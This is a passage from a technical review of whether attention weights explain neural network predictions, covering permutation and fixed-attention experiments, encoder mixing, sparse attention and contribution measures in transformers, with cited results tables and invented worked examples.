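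With a small change, the designer could pass the last hidden state of the hypothesis directly to the classifier, along with the weighted average. Uniform attention would then test whether the network needs to select words from the premise, which is the question of interest. Other designs already avoid the problem. Neely and colleagues' BiLSTM used a constant query for both texts, and the baseline by Hermann and colleagues read the question and the document as one sequence. Whether learned attention is functionally necessary therefore depends on the architecture as well as the task.

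The translation experiment is fairer because, with uniform weights, the decoder still receives the average of the source sentence's hidden states, along with its own previous state and the last word it produced. It loses only the ability to draw on different source words at different steps. On Multi30k, a collection of image descriptions, the model scored 20.9 BLEU when trained with uniform weights, but 1.9 when they were imposed only after training. On News Commentary, training with uniform weights gave only 3.9. News sentences are usually longer than image descriptions, so the average has to represent more words. These losses are good evidence that translation with a recurrent encoder benefits from learned attention.

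### A necessary mechanism can still rank words wrongly

Suppose an experiment does prove that a network needs its attention weights. It doesn't follow that the words with the largest weights are the reasons for the prediction. An invented example with the wiring above shows why. The premise is "a man sleeps", the hypothesis is "the man is running", and the final layer gives the premise's hidden states these scores:

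| Word | Weight | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| man | 0.90 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| sleeps | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The weighted scores are 0.15, 2.70 and 0.15, so the network predicts a contradiction with a probability of 0.87. Uniform weights would give three equal scores and reduce the network's accuracy to chance. Attention is therefore necessary here, and the weights fully determine which class wins. But the heat map highlights "man", and the two texts agree about the man and conflict over what he is doing. The network uses positions in the premise as a code for the three answers. Training could produce such a code because information about the hypothesis can reach the classifier only through the weights.

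Vashishth and colleagues ran another test, which they take as evidence that weights track importance outside classification. Like Serrano and Smith, they compared removing the largest weight with removing a random one, but they used Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure the difference in how far the prediction moved. The difference was substantial in pair-sequence tasks and translation but small in classification, even when the largest weight far exceeded the random one. When they repeated Jain and Wallace's shuffling test, they found the same pattern, with the classifiers' predictions changing little even when the largest weight was above 0.75.

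The invented network would pass this removal test. Without "man", the other two words get a weight of 0.5 each, and the probability of a contradiction falls from 0.87 to 0.10. As in Serrano and Smith's experiments, the removal shows that a hidden state mattered, but not whether the word at that position was the reason. There is reason to doubt that it was, because attention agrees only weakly with word-level measures in question answering, and attribution methods give better word alignments than attention does in translation.

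### Human judgements of attention

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people to judge the weights. They took 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with permuted weights from IMDB, and the same from bAbI. Annotators looked at the three words with the largest weights and decided whether these were relevant to the model's prediction. Their agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.84 on IMDB and 0.82 on bAbI. The table gives percentages of each set of examples:

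| Top three words and prediction | IMDB, original | IMDB, permuted | bAbI, original | bAbI, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, correct | 79.5 | 9.5 | 97 | 9.5 |
| Relevant, wrong | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Not relevant, correct | 11.5 | 74.5 | 1 | 14.5 |
| Not relevant, wrong | 4.5 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 63.5 |

With permuted weights, 84% of the predictions were still correct on IMDB but only 24% on bAbI. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention explains the prediction in pair-sequence tasks but not in single-sequence tasks. The human judgements add little to that argument because people found the original weights plausible in both tasks, judging them relevant in 84% of IMDB examples and 98.5% of bAbI examples. The contrast between the tasks comes from the accuracy with permuted weights, which repeats the earlier permutation result.

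The permuted bAbI examples contain better evidence than the headline figures. In 22% of them, the shuffle happened to give relevant words the highest weights. The network was right in 43% of those cases, but in only 19% of the others. If it had used positions as an arbitrary code, putting the highest weights on relevant words should not have helped. This suggests that the bAbI network selected the words a person would select, though the comparison rests on about 22 examples. On IMDB, giving relevant words the highest weights made no such difference (79% against 85%).

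A plausible heat map may still fail to help its readers. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied whether heat maps increased people's trust in a model and reliance on it, using only tasks in which attention correlates well with other measures of importance. They concluded that attention does not work as an explanation even in those tasks. But trust is a questionable measure, because a faithful explanation of a bad model should reduce it. Speed is easier to interpret. Bastings and Filippova cite an experiment by Strout and colleagues (2019) in which people finished a task faster with heat maps from supervised attention, which learns from examples of where the weights should go, than with ordinary learned attention or random weights. If an explanation is meant to help people work, training the weights to be plausible may be sensible, but weights trained this way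 give no special insight into the model.

### Permuting the weights of a transformer

The comparison with a gate does not apply to self-attention, so Vashishth and colleagues expected transformers to depend on their attention weights even when the task has only one text. They fine-tuned BERT for single-sequence and pair-sequence tasks and trained a standard transformer to translate from English to German. They then permuted the attention weights, adding one layer at a time. Performance fell substantially on all three types of task. Translation performance fell most when they permuted cross-attention or the first step of the decoder, which almost stopped information from flowing out of the encoder.

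This is weaker evidence than it appears that a transformer needs learned attention weights. The weights were changed only after training, so BERT's loss should be compared with the 5.1 points the recurrent IMDB classifier lost when its weights were permuted, not with the 0.8 points lost after retraining. Damage also accumulates across stacked layers, because each layer receives the scrambled output of the one below. Testing whether a transformer needs learned attention weights requires training one without them.

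### Fixed attention in translation

*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) replaces the computed self-attention weights with a fixed bell curve. Each head centres its curve on the current word, the word before it or the word after it. The centre gets a weight of 0.40, its neighbours 0.24 each and the words two places away 0.054 each, whatever the words are. The model still learns how to turn each position into a value vector, so it can adapt the vectors that the fixed weights combine.

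Cross-attention is harder to fix because the source sentence and its translation differ in length. You and colleagues divided the average length of the source sentences by that of the translations and multiplied the position of each output word by this ratio. A curve around the resulting position in the source then supplied the weights. In a further version, they kept self-attention fixed and allowed the whole model just one learned head, for cross-attention in the last decoder layer. The table gives BLEU scores:

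| Translation task | All attention learned | Self-attention fixed | Self- and cross-attention fixed | One learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, small dataset | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| English–Japanese | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| English–Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| English–German, large dataset | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English–French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |
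| Average of all eight tasks tested | 28.8 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.6 |

Fixing self-attention lowered scores by 0.3 points on average, and fixing cross-attention as well lowered them by another 6.9. The sole-channel objection does not apply, because fixed cross-attention still passes source vectors to the decoder and only removes its ability to select among them. English–Japanese lost half of its original score, and English–French lost about an eighth. This would be expected if fixed positions work better when the two languages have similar word order, although the French dataset was also far larger.

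Self-attention layers remain useful when their weights are fixed. On English–Romanian translation, removing the layers lowered BLEU from 33.0 to 27.0, while fixing their weights lowered it only to 32.9. The model hardly needs to compute how much information each position receives from its neighbours, as long as it receives some. You et al. did find that learned weights have some benefits, for instance in making verbs agree with distant subjects.

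A concurrent study reached a similar result with different patterns. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, left the decoder alone and fixed seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer. Three heads put all their weight on the current, previous or next word. The other four spread it over the earlier words, the later words, or the whole sentence with an emphasis on its start or its end. In a further model they fixed the eighth head as well, on the last word:

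| Translation task | Eight learned heads | Seven fixed, one learned | Eight fixed heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 25.02 | 24.63 | 24.64 |
| German–English | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.56 |
| English–Vietnamese | 29.85 | 31.05 | 31.45 |
| Vietnamese–English | 26.15 | 29.16 | 28.97 |

The German models had 2.9 million training sentences and the Vietnamese models only 133,000. With so little data, the fixed patterns beat the learned weights by up to 3 points, presumably because the model didn't have to learn that neighbouring words matter.

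The one learned head did help with ambiguous words. Raganato and colleagues tested whether their German–English models preferred the right translation of such a word to a wrong one. In a model with a single decoder layer, switching off the learned head reduced accuracy on one test set from 79.3% to 76.1%. With six decoder layers, it fell from 83.4% to 81.6%. The right sense of a word may depend on a clue anywhere in the sentence, and a fixed pattern can't adjust to where that clue is.

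A fixed head's heat map is the same for any two sentences of equal length, so it can't explain why one of them got a particular translation. Everything specific to the sentence is in the vectors. A standard transformer may well rely on the weights it has learned, as the IMDB classifier did. But the fixed-head results weaken the claim that attention must be functionally necessary wherever it doesn't work like a gate. Encoder self-attention isn't a gate in Vashishth and colleagues' sense, yet translation models can learn to do without computing its weights.

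### Constant attention in pretrained models

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) asked a related question about transformers already trained on large amounts of text. They ran each model over a collection of texts, averaged each head's grid of weights across the texts, and replaced the weights the head would normally compute with that average. Position 5 then gives position 4 the same weight in every text. Words still receive information from other words, but in proportions that don't depend on what the words are.

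They tested two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on six English tasks. They froze the pretrained parameters and trained a small classifier on the vectors from all the layers. Only the classifier could adapt to the constant attention weights, so this test falls between the two kinds that Vashishth and colleagues used.

Constant weights lowered the scores by 8% on average. Replacing only half of the heads, chosen by a procedure that estimates which ones depend least on the input, made little or no difference and sometimes helped. The table gives results for the smaller RoBERTa, including a version in which each position attends only to itself:

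| Task | Computed weights | Constant weights | Each position alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Inference (MultiNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The drop in score varies between tasks much more than the average suggests. Hassid and colleagues write that no drop exceeded 20%, but the drop on CoLA is 34% of the original score, so the limit seems to hold only in absolute points. CoLA tests grammaticality, which depends on relations between particular words that a fixed attention pattern will often miss. The small drop on MRPC means less, since some of the models with constant weights scored little better than a program that always gives the more common answer.

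MultiNLI is the most useful row for judging the earlier drop in accuracy, when Vashishth and colleagues' recurrent network fell from 61.1% to 34.5%. RoBERTa with constant attention weights still reached 69% on this task. Even when no position inside the model received information from any other, accuracy was 63%, because the classifier on top combined vectors from both texts. This is not a controlled comparison, since RoBERTa's pretraining gives it a large advantage, and some of the accuracy may come from cues in one text alone. Still, a model can stay well above chance on inference without input-dependent attention weights, provided the classifier receives information from both texts.

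The constant patterns help explain why the losses were modest. In about 90% of RoBERTa's heads, the average grid had a diagonal pattern, with each position attending mostly to itself or its neighbours. About 40% of the heads put most of their weight on the special markers at the start and end of the text. A heat map from one of these heads would look much the same for any sentence.

These models date from 2019 to 2021, and the results may not carry over to stronger ones. Hassid and colleagues found that the better a model was with its normal attention, the more its performance dropped with constant weights. The drop was also larger when the models had to predict missing words, which was BERT's pretraining task. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts words, rose by 1 to 1.5 from a starting value of about 2.

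Hassid and colleagues suspect that specialisation caused this larger loss, because models adapt less easily to a change in the task they were built for. As support, they tested ELECTRA, a similar model with a different pretraining task, and its log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA started at 3.51, so it already predicted words poorly and had less accuracy to lose. The results fit equally well with the view that predicting words accurately requires attention weights that depend on the input. That would matter more for today's language models, which are pretrained to predict the next word.

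## Recurrent, convolutional and absent encoders compared

A heat map of attention weights over words is accurate only if each vector mostly represents the word at its position, regardless of how the network obtains the weights. Recurrent encoders mix information across the whole text, convolutional encoders mix it only between nearby words, and a network without an encoder doesn't mix it at all. Comparing these networks, and trying to fix the recurrent ones, helps explain why so many predictions changed little when the attention weights changed a lot.

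### How mixing makes the weights matter less

Suppose a simple recurrent network stores one number. At each step, it keeps 80% of that number and adds a value for the new word. If the words of "a tedious film" have the values 0, −4 and 0, the hidden states are 0, −4 and −3.2. Putting all the attention weight on "film" then gives a strongly negative output, although "film" itself is neutral. A bidirectional encoder also reads the text backwards, so "tedious" affects the hidden state for "a" as well.

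When mixing makes the hidden states similar, the weights hardly affect the output. Take two positions with weights of 0.9 and 0.1:

| Hidden values | Output | Output with the weights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 2.1 | 2.01 | 2.09 |
| 2 and −2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |

Swapping the weights reverses the heat map in both cases, but it changes the prediction only when the hidden values differ.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this similarity in LSTMs. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean h̄ of all the hidden states in the text:

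conicity = (1/n) Σ cos(hᵢ, h̄)

It is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. The LSTMs had values between 0.43 and 0.77, depending on the dataset, while vectors with random directions had values between 0.02 and 0.30.

Conicity is only a rough guide, because the final layer may respond to a small part of the hidden state. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity above 0.99, yet a final layer that uses only the second entry gets opposite values from them. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) avoid this problem in *Staying True to Your Word* by calculating what the network would predict if a single position had all the attention weight. In a two-class task, a neutral word should give a probability near 0.5. In their BiLSTM, the average probability over positions was 0.89 on AG News and 0.71 on SST, so many neutral words must have favoured a class quite strongly. The average was only 0.57 on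 the much longer anemia notes.

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) estimated how many words influence one hidden state. They calculated each word's share of the total gradient influence and took the entropy of these shares, scaled so that 0 means a single influential word and 1 means equal influence from all words. BiLSTMs scored 0.71 on IMDB and 0.93 on SST. In a 19-word SST sentence, 0.93 corresponds to about 15 equally influential words, and in a 179-word IMDB review, 0.71 corresponds to about 40. The measure captures only a word's influence on the hidden state's length, not its direction, but it suggests that very few hidden states represent one word.

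### Erasing hidden states under three encoders

Serrano and Smith varied the encoder while keeping the rest of the network similar. Their recurrent encoder read the whole text in both directions, and their convolutional encoder combined each word with up to two neighbours on either side. A third network applied attention directly to the word vectors. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications for the networks with a single attention layer over all the words:

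| Dataset | Recurrent | Convolutional | No encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 75.5 | 73.1 | 72.3 |
| IMDB | 49.1 | 48.2 | 45.4 |
| Amazon | 56.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| Yelp | 62.3 | 60.7 | 58.2 |

(The reviews have five or ten possible ratings, which is why the scores are low.)

Erasing hidden states in ranked order flipped decisions much sooner with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one, and sooner still without an encoder. In the network without an encoder, only 0.5% to 12.4% of the Amazon reviews, depending on the ranking, kept their original class after half their words were erased.

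The encoder also affected which ranking worked best. Without an encoder, ranking by the gradient lost its usual advantage. Ranking by attention worked about as well or better, and ranking by the product of the two often worked better still.

The ranking comparison is stronger evidence than how soon decisions flipped. Random erasure also flipped decisions sooner in most of the encoderless networks, especially on Amazon, so their decisions were probably easier to flip to begin with. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is because the word vectors alone have to encode the decision. Decisions that are easier to flip would flip sooner under every ranking, but this would not obviously narrow the gap between the attention and gradient rankings.

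The difference between recurrent and convolutional encoders was much smaller in the hierarchical networks, where the final attention layer averages sentences. Amazon reviews are so short that a convolution over five sentences covers most of the text. This fits the idea that the important factor is how much of the text an encoder mixes, rather than whether it is recurrent.

### What a readable model costs

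Jain and Wallace also tested an encoder that passes each word vector separately through a small layer. On the classification datasets, the average Kendall's tau between attention and gradients was 0.65 to 0.81, compared with 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM. On the hockey and baseball messages, it rose from about 0.1 with the BiLSTM to 0.65 with this encoder. Attention's agreement with leave-one-out importance was also higher, by about 0.375 on average.

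Some of this agreement follows from the arithmetic of a network without mixing, as explained earlier. But this doesn't make the result an artefact, because the same arithmetic allows a heat map to describe the effects of words.

Agreement improved in question answering too, to 0.48 on CNN and between 0.66 and 0.84 on the three bAbI tasks. However, Jain and Wallace report that these networks were markedly worse at answering the questions. Mohankumar and colleagues give accuracies in per cent for a similar network without mixing:

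| Dataset | LSTM | No mixing |
|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment) | 81.8 | 80.1 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 89.5 | 88.3 |
| Amazon (sentiment) | 93.7 | 87.9 |
| Diabetes (diagnosis) | 92.3 | 85.4 |
| SNLI (inference) | 78.2 | 75.4 |
| CNN (questions) | 63.1 | 37.4 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 99.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 40.1 | 33.2 |
| bAbI, three supporting facts | 47.7 | 31.6 |

Without mixing information between words, performance drops slightly on most of the classification tasks but greatly on the simplest bAbI task. Suppose the story is "Sandra went to the garden. Daniel went to the kitchen." Without mixing, "garden" has the same vector whoever went there, so the network has no basis for choosing "garden" over "kitchen" when the question is "Where is Sandra?" An LSTM can record at "garden" that Sandra went there, and attention can then select that position.

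Mixing therefore sometimes makes useful attention possible. If a heat map highlights "garden", it correctly shows where the LSTM found the answer, but it leaves out "Sandra", even though the selection depended on that name.

Convolutional encoders had the same trade-off. Jain and Wallace found them comparable to the BiLSTM in classification but much worse in question answering. Even local mixing can move a highlight to the wrong word. Jain and Wallace's widest convolution spans seven words, which covers both "Sandra" and "garden" when centred on "the" but not when centred on "garden". A network could therefore answer correctly while its heat map highlights "the". Serrano and Smith cite a similar finding by Koehn and Knowles (2017) that recurrent encoders in translation can shift attention to a neighbouring word.

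### Two meanings of "attention-only"

A network without recurrent layers is sometimes described as using only attention, whether it applies attention directly to word vectors or is a transformer. The difference matters for explanation because a transformer's self-attention mixes information from different words before the final layer. On the measure used by Meister and colleagues, hidden states in a transformer classifier scored 0.76 on IMDB and 0.73 on SST, so removing recurrence had not removed the mixing.

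Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, compared both designs with recurrent and convolutional encoders. They put the same kind of attention layer, with a constant query, on top of five encoders, including BERT. They deleted words from the input instead of erasing hidden states, so their test applies directly to the words in a heat map. The table gives averages over five classification datasets and two scoring formulas:

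| Encoder | F1 | Decisions flipped by deleting the top word by attention | Share of words deleted before a flip, by attention | The same, by attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.88 | 4.8% | 59% | 52% |
| LSTM | 0.84 | 6.2% | 56% | 44% |
| GRU (gated recurrent unit) | 0.84 | 6.2% | 57% | 43% |
| Convolutional | 0.83 | 9.3% | 45% | 27% |
| Each word alone | 0.83 | 8.0% | 41% | 17% |

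BERT has no recurrence, yet its attention ranking was the least efficient. The two encoders that mix information between words the least had the most efficient rankings, and their F1 was only about 1 point lower than that of the recurrent encoders. These are averages, and results differed widely between datasets. When words were ranked by attention, flipping a decision took 88% of them on the drug-reaction tweets but only 28% on the anemia notes.

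The last row shows that attention has another problem besides mixing. Without mixing, the attention ranking still needed 41% of the words, while multiplying the weights by the gradient reduced this to 17%. The likely reason is that attention weights have no sign, even when the encoder is removed. Relative to the gradient, attention did worse here than in Serrano and Smith's encoderless networks, perhaps because the datasets were different.

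### Making hidden states less alike

If similar hidden states make attention weights uninformative, making the states less similar should help. Mohankumar and colleagues tried this in two ways. Their Orthogonal LSTM removes the part of each new hidden state that lies along the mean of the earlier ones. If the new state is (3, 1) and the earlier mean is (2, 0), the network keeps only (0, 1). Their Diversity LSTM is an ordinary LSTM trained with an added penalty proportional to conicity.

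The table compares the ordinary LSTM with the Diversity LSTM. The last column gives the Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradient importance:

| Dataset | Conicity | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 → 0.20 | 81.8 → 80.0 | 0.71 → 0.83 |
| Amazon | 0.50 → 0.05 | 93.7 → 92.9 | 0.43 → 0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.77 → 0.15 | 93.6 → 91.0 | 0.72 → 0.96 |
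| Quora (paraphrases) | 0.59 → 0.04 | 78.7 → 78.4 | 0.19 → 0.58 |
| SNLI | 0.56 → 0.12 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 0.58 → 0.51 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 0.56 → 0.07 | 99.1 → 100.0 | 0.56 → 0.91 |
| CNN | 0.45 → 0.06 | 63.1 → 58.2 | 0.58 → 0.75 |

Shuffling the attention weights now changed the outputs considerably, and erasing hidden states in attention order flipped decisions sooner, as the mechanism predicts. Accuracy losses were mostly small, and on bAbI the repaired network kept the ability that the network without mixing had lost.

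The ordinary LSTM also put 28.6% of its attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews, although punctuation makes up only 11.0% of the tokens. The Diversity LSTM put 3.1% there. Attention to a full stop may be sensible in a recurrent network, since the hidden state there can summarise the preceding sentence, so these weights could be faithful to the network and still be almost useless to a reader.

SNLI is an exception, because conicity and agreement with gradients both fell sharply. Hidden states can differ from each other and still contain a lot of information from other words. Making them dissimilar therefore ensures that the weights matter, but not that each weight reflects the importance of its own word.

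The correlations for the ordinary LSTM also bear on the dispute about Kendall's tau. On 20 Newsgroups the Pearson correlation was 0.72, while Jain and Wallace's tau was about 0.1. The networks were trained separately, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But Pearson correlation depends mostly on the largest values, so the gap suggests that attention and gradients were often highest for the same words but ranked the rest differently.

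### Tying each hidden state to its word

Tutek and Šnajder addressed the link between a hidden state and its word directly. One version of their BiLSTM adds a penalty for the distance between each hidden state and the vector eᵢ of the word at that position:

penalty = (δ/n) Σ ‖hᵢ − eᵢ‖²

The constant δ sets the strength of the penalty. A second version also learns to predict hidden words from their context, as BERT does. A third simply attaches the original word vector to the hidden state. The table gives the loss of F1, in points, when they shuffled the additive attention weights after training:

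| Dataset | Ordinary BiLSTM | Word vector attached | Distance penalty | Predicting hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 3.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 14.1 | 28.2 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| IMDB | 13.4 | 14.0 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| Anemia | 22.4 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

With their learned weights, the modified networks scored at most 2.7 points below the ordinary one. The penalty therefore made the predictions much more dependent on attention with only a small drop in score.

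It is easy to read too much into the size of the losses, because F1 can fall sharply when a modest shift in the scores stops a network from predicting the positive class. In one experiment on the anemia notes, making the weights uniform reduced F1 from 91.0 to zero. The predictions from single positions are more reliable evidence. On AG News, the distance penalty lowered the average probability of these predictions from 0.89 to 0.62, much closer to the 0.5 that a neutral word should give.

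Tutek and Šnajder also tried attaching the word vector to the hidden state, which made little difference on most datasets. On SST, this raised the estimated mutual information, a measure of how much the hidden state reveals about its own word, from 2.3 to 5.1, slightly more than the distance penalty did. Yet the average probability from single positions fell only from 0.71 to 0.69, compared with 0.59 for the penalty. Preserving a word's own information is not enough if the hidden state also contains strong evidence from other words.

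Tutek and Šnajder also increased the mixing by stacking more LSTM layers in the ordinary network. On IMDB, shuffling the weights lowered performance by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. On SST, the drops were 5.0, 1.2 and 0.7. Performance with the learned weights hardly changed as layers were added. Tutek and Šnajder call these experiments preliminary, but the results are persuasive because the weights matter less as mixing increases and more when the penalty reduces it.

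This greater sensitivity to the weights is better understood as a requirement for interpretability than as proof of it, although Tutek and Šnajder regard it as a sign of interpretability. A network that uses positions in the premise as an arbitrary code for its answers, like the invented one in the previous section, would be very sensitive to shuffling and still highlight the wrong words.

Some attention heat maps are uninformative because of the model's starting values, not its encoder. When Tutek and Šnajder used their software's default starting values, dot-product attention always produced uniform weights. The weights became informative only after the researchers gave the query larger random starting values.

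### A separate score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras left the encoder alone and added a learned score s(xᵢ) for each word in the vocabulary. The score is the same wherever the word appears, and it multiplies the attention weight:

output = α₁s(x₁)h₁ + … + αₙs(xₙ)hₙ

This gives the network a direct way to make "tedious" count more than "film", whatever the encoder has mixed into their hidden states. In the simplest version, when words were deleted in order of attention times gradient, the share that had to be deleted to flip a decision fell from 44% to 20% for the LSTM and from 52% to 29% for BERT. For the network that processes each word alone, it fell only from 17% to 15%. The repair therefore helped most where the encoder mixed words most. It did not generally reduce accuracy. On the anemia notes, the average number of deleted words fell from 220 to 44.

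But the repair did not generally make the attention weights themselves more informative. Deleting the word with the largest weight flipped 4.8% of the LSTM's decisions, down from 6.2%, and 6.0% of the word-by-word network's, down from 8.0%. The new score carries part of each word's importance, which a heat map of αᵢ leaves out. The gradient with respect to αᵢ includes s(xᵢ), which explains why the combined ranking improved so much. Anyone using this design should therefore display the combined score.

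Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that this combined ranking needed fewer deletions than three attribution methods in 40 of 50 comparisons. However, they applied those methods to networks without the new score, so the results may partly reflect which networks' predictions were easier to flip.

### Sparse attention

A different approach is to make the heat map simpler. Softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, but the alternative called sparsemax often does:

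αᵢ = max(sᵢ − t, 0), where t is the number that makes the weights sum to 1

For "a tedious film", with scores of 0, 2 and 1, the threshold t is 1, so sparsemax gives "tedious" all the weight, whereas softmax gave the three words 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The sparsemax explanation looks much cleaner, but the output still depends on the whole sentence if the hidden state at "tedious" does.

Meister and colleagues tested sparse attention in BiLSTMs and transformers on three classification datasets and found no evidence that it improved explanations. Each hidden state still depended on many words. In BiLSTMs, the entropy of the words' influence was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax on IMDB, and 0.93 and 0.91 on SST. The largest change from softmax to sparsemax was in the transformer on SST, where entropy fell from 0.73 to 0.63. Attention agreed notably better with the importance of hidden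 states than with the importance of words, so a sparse heat map may identify a few influential hidden states but not a few influential words.

They also found that agreement between attention and word importance declined on IMDB as they made the weights sparser. They suggest that sparsity may encourage a network to spread information over more hidden states. The decline is weaker evidence than it seems, because sparse weights contain many ties at zero. Their version of Kendall's tau adjusts for ties, but its maximum still falls when only one of the two rankings has them. If 5 words in a text of 100 have non-zero weights, 4,465 of the 4,950 pairs are tied. Even perfect agreement on the other 485 pairs gives a tau of only √(485/4,950), or 0.31. So some of the decline could have occurred even if attention identified the important words equally well.

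More recent work on transformers is more favorable to sparsity. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that reduces the number of attention connections a pretrained model uses while keeping its original loss. The computation for a task then concentrates in a few heads and connections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, credits this kind of training with making attention patterns interpretable.

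These results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier ones. In a BiLSTM classifier, sparse attention comes after the recurrent encoder has already mixed the words, so it cannot undo the mixing. In a transformer, self-attention does the mixing, and setting one of its weights to zero removes a direct route between two positions, which could make the hidden states easier to trace to particular words. The aims also differ, since simplifying the connections inside a model is not the same as producing a faithful heat map for one prediction. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* warns against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations of a model's behaviour.

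## Measurements inside transformers and large language models

Training a transformer for sparse attention makes its attention weights easier to interpret. Researchers can also measure what each position adds to a layer's output without changing the model, and try to trace those additions from layer to layer. The results often differ from the attention weights. In some current language models, for example, the first token receives most of the attention but adds very little to the output.

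### Weight and contribution in one layer

Before a transformer head adds up its vectors, it multiplies each one by two learned matrices. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore write the head's output at position i as

yᵢ = αᵢ₁f(x₁) + … + αᵢₙf(xₙ)

where xⱼ is the vector that enters the layer at position j and f stands for the two multiplications. The contribution of position j is αᵢⱼf(xⱼ), and its size depends on both factors. A position with a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08. A position with a weight of 0.2 and a transformed vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4, which is five times as large, although a heat map would show it as much less important.

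Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT on 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of f(x) typically varied by about 22% around its average. Attention weights vary far more, so for many words the weight roughly indicates the size of the contribution.

Attention weight is a poor guide for the special markers that BERT's input format adds to every text. The marker that separates two passages often gets a very large weight, but the larger its weight, the shorter its transformed vector tends to be. The Spearman rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for this marker, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary words. Clark and colleagues (2019) had already noticed that changing the weight on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions. They suggested that a head puts its weight there when nothing else in the text is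 useful to it, and the short vectors support this.

BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter transformed vectors. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its transformed vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight, so a heat map of the weights does not show this adjustment.

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a transformer to translate German into English, then matched each English word to the German word with the largest cross-attention weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate against human alignments was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. A standard statistical aligner, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4%.

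These error rates apply only if the rows of the heat map are labelled correctly. In the early layers, the largest weights fell on the source word corresponding to the English word that the decoder had just read. When Kobayashi and colleagues matched the weights to the word the decoder was about to produce, the best error rates rose to 47.7% and 41.4%. So anyone who labels the rows of an early-layer map with the output words, as one would for a 2014 recurrent translator, will often be one word off.

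### Attention sinks

In language models that generate text from left to right, the first token often receives a large share of the attention, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head still has to assign all its weight when no token is relevant, and the first token is the only one that every position can attend to.

Attention sinks can distort averages. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) measured how the average weight between two tokens falls with the distance between them. The average fell steeply up to a distance of about 40 to 50 tokens and then levelled off. At a distance of exactly 100 tokens it jumped, reaching 3.7 times its value at a distance of 5 in one small LLaMA model. The tokens at that distance happened to include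 the first token of the text, and Dangal and Shakya dropped the measurement.

The length of a contribution shows that sinks add little, but it leaves out direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction by measuring how far each contribution extends along the head's output o:

cⱼ = αⱼ × (‖f(xⱼ)‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(f(xⱼ), o)

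The three factors are the attention weight, the relative length of the transformed vector, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. Contribution weights sum to 1, like attention weights, but they are negative for positions that work against the output. An invented head with three positions shows the difference:

| Position | Attention weight | Transformed vector | Weight × length | Contribution weight |
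|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | (−0.2, 0) | 0.14 | −0.39 |
| Second | 0.2 | (2, 1) | 0.45 | 1.11 |
| Third | 0.1 | (1, −2) | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The output is (0.36, 0). The first position has 70% of the attention but slightly reduces the output. Multiplying weight by length correctly ranks the second position highest, but it doesn't show that the first position's effect is negative.

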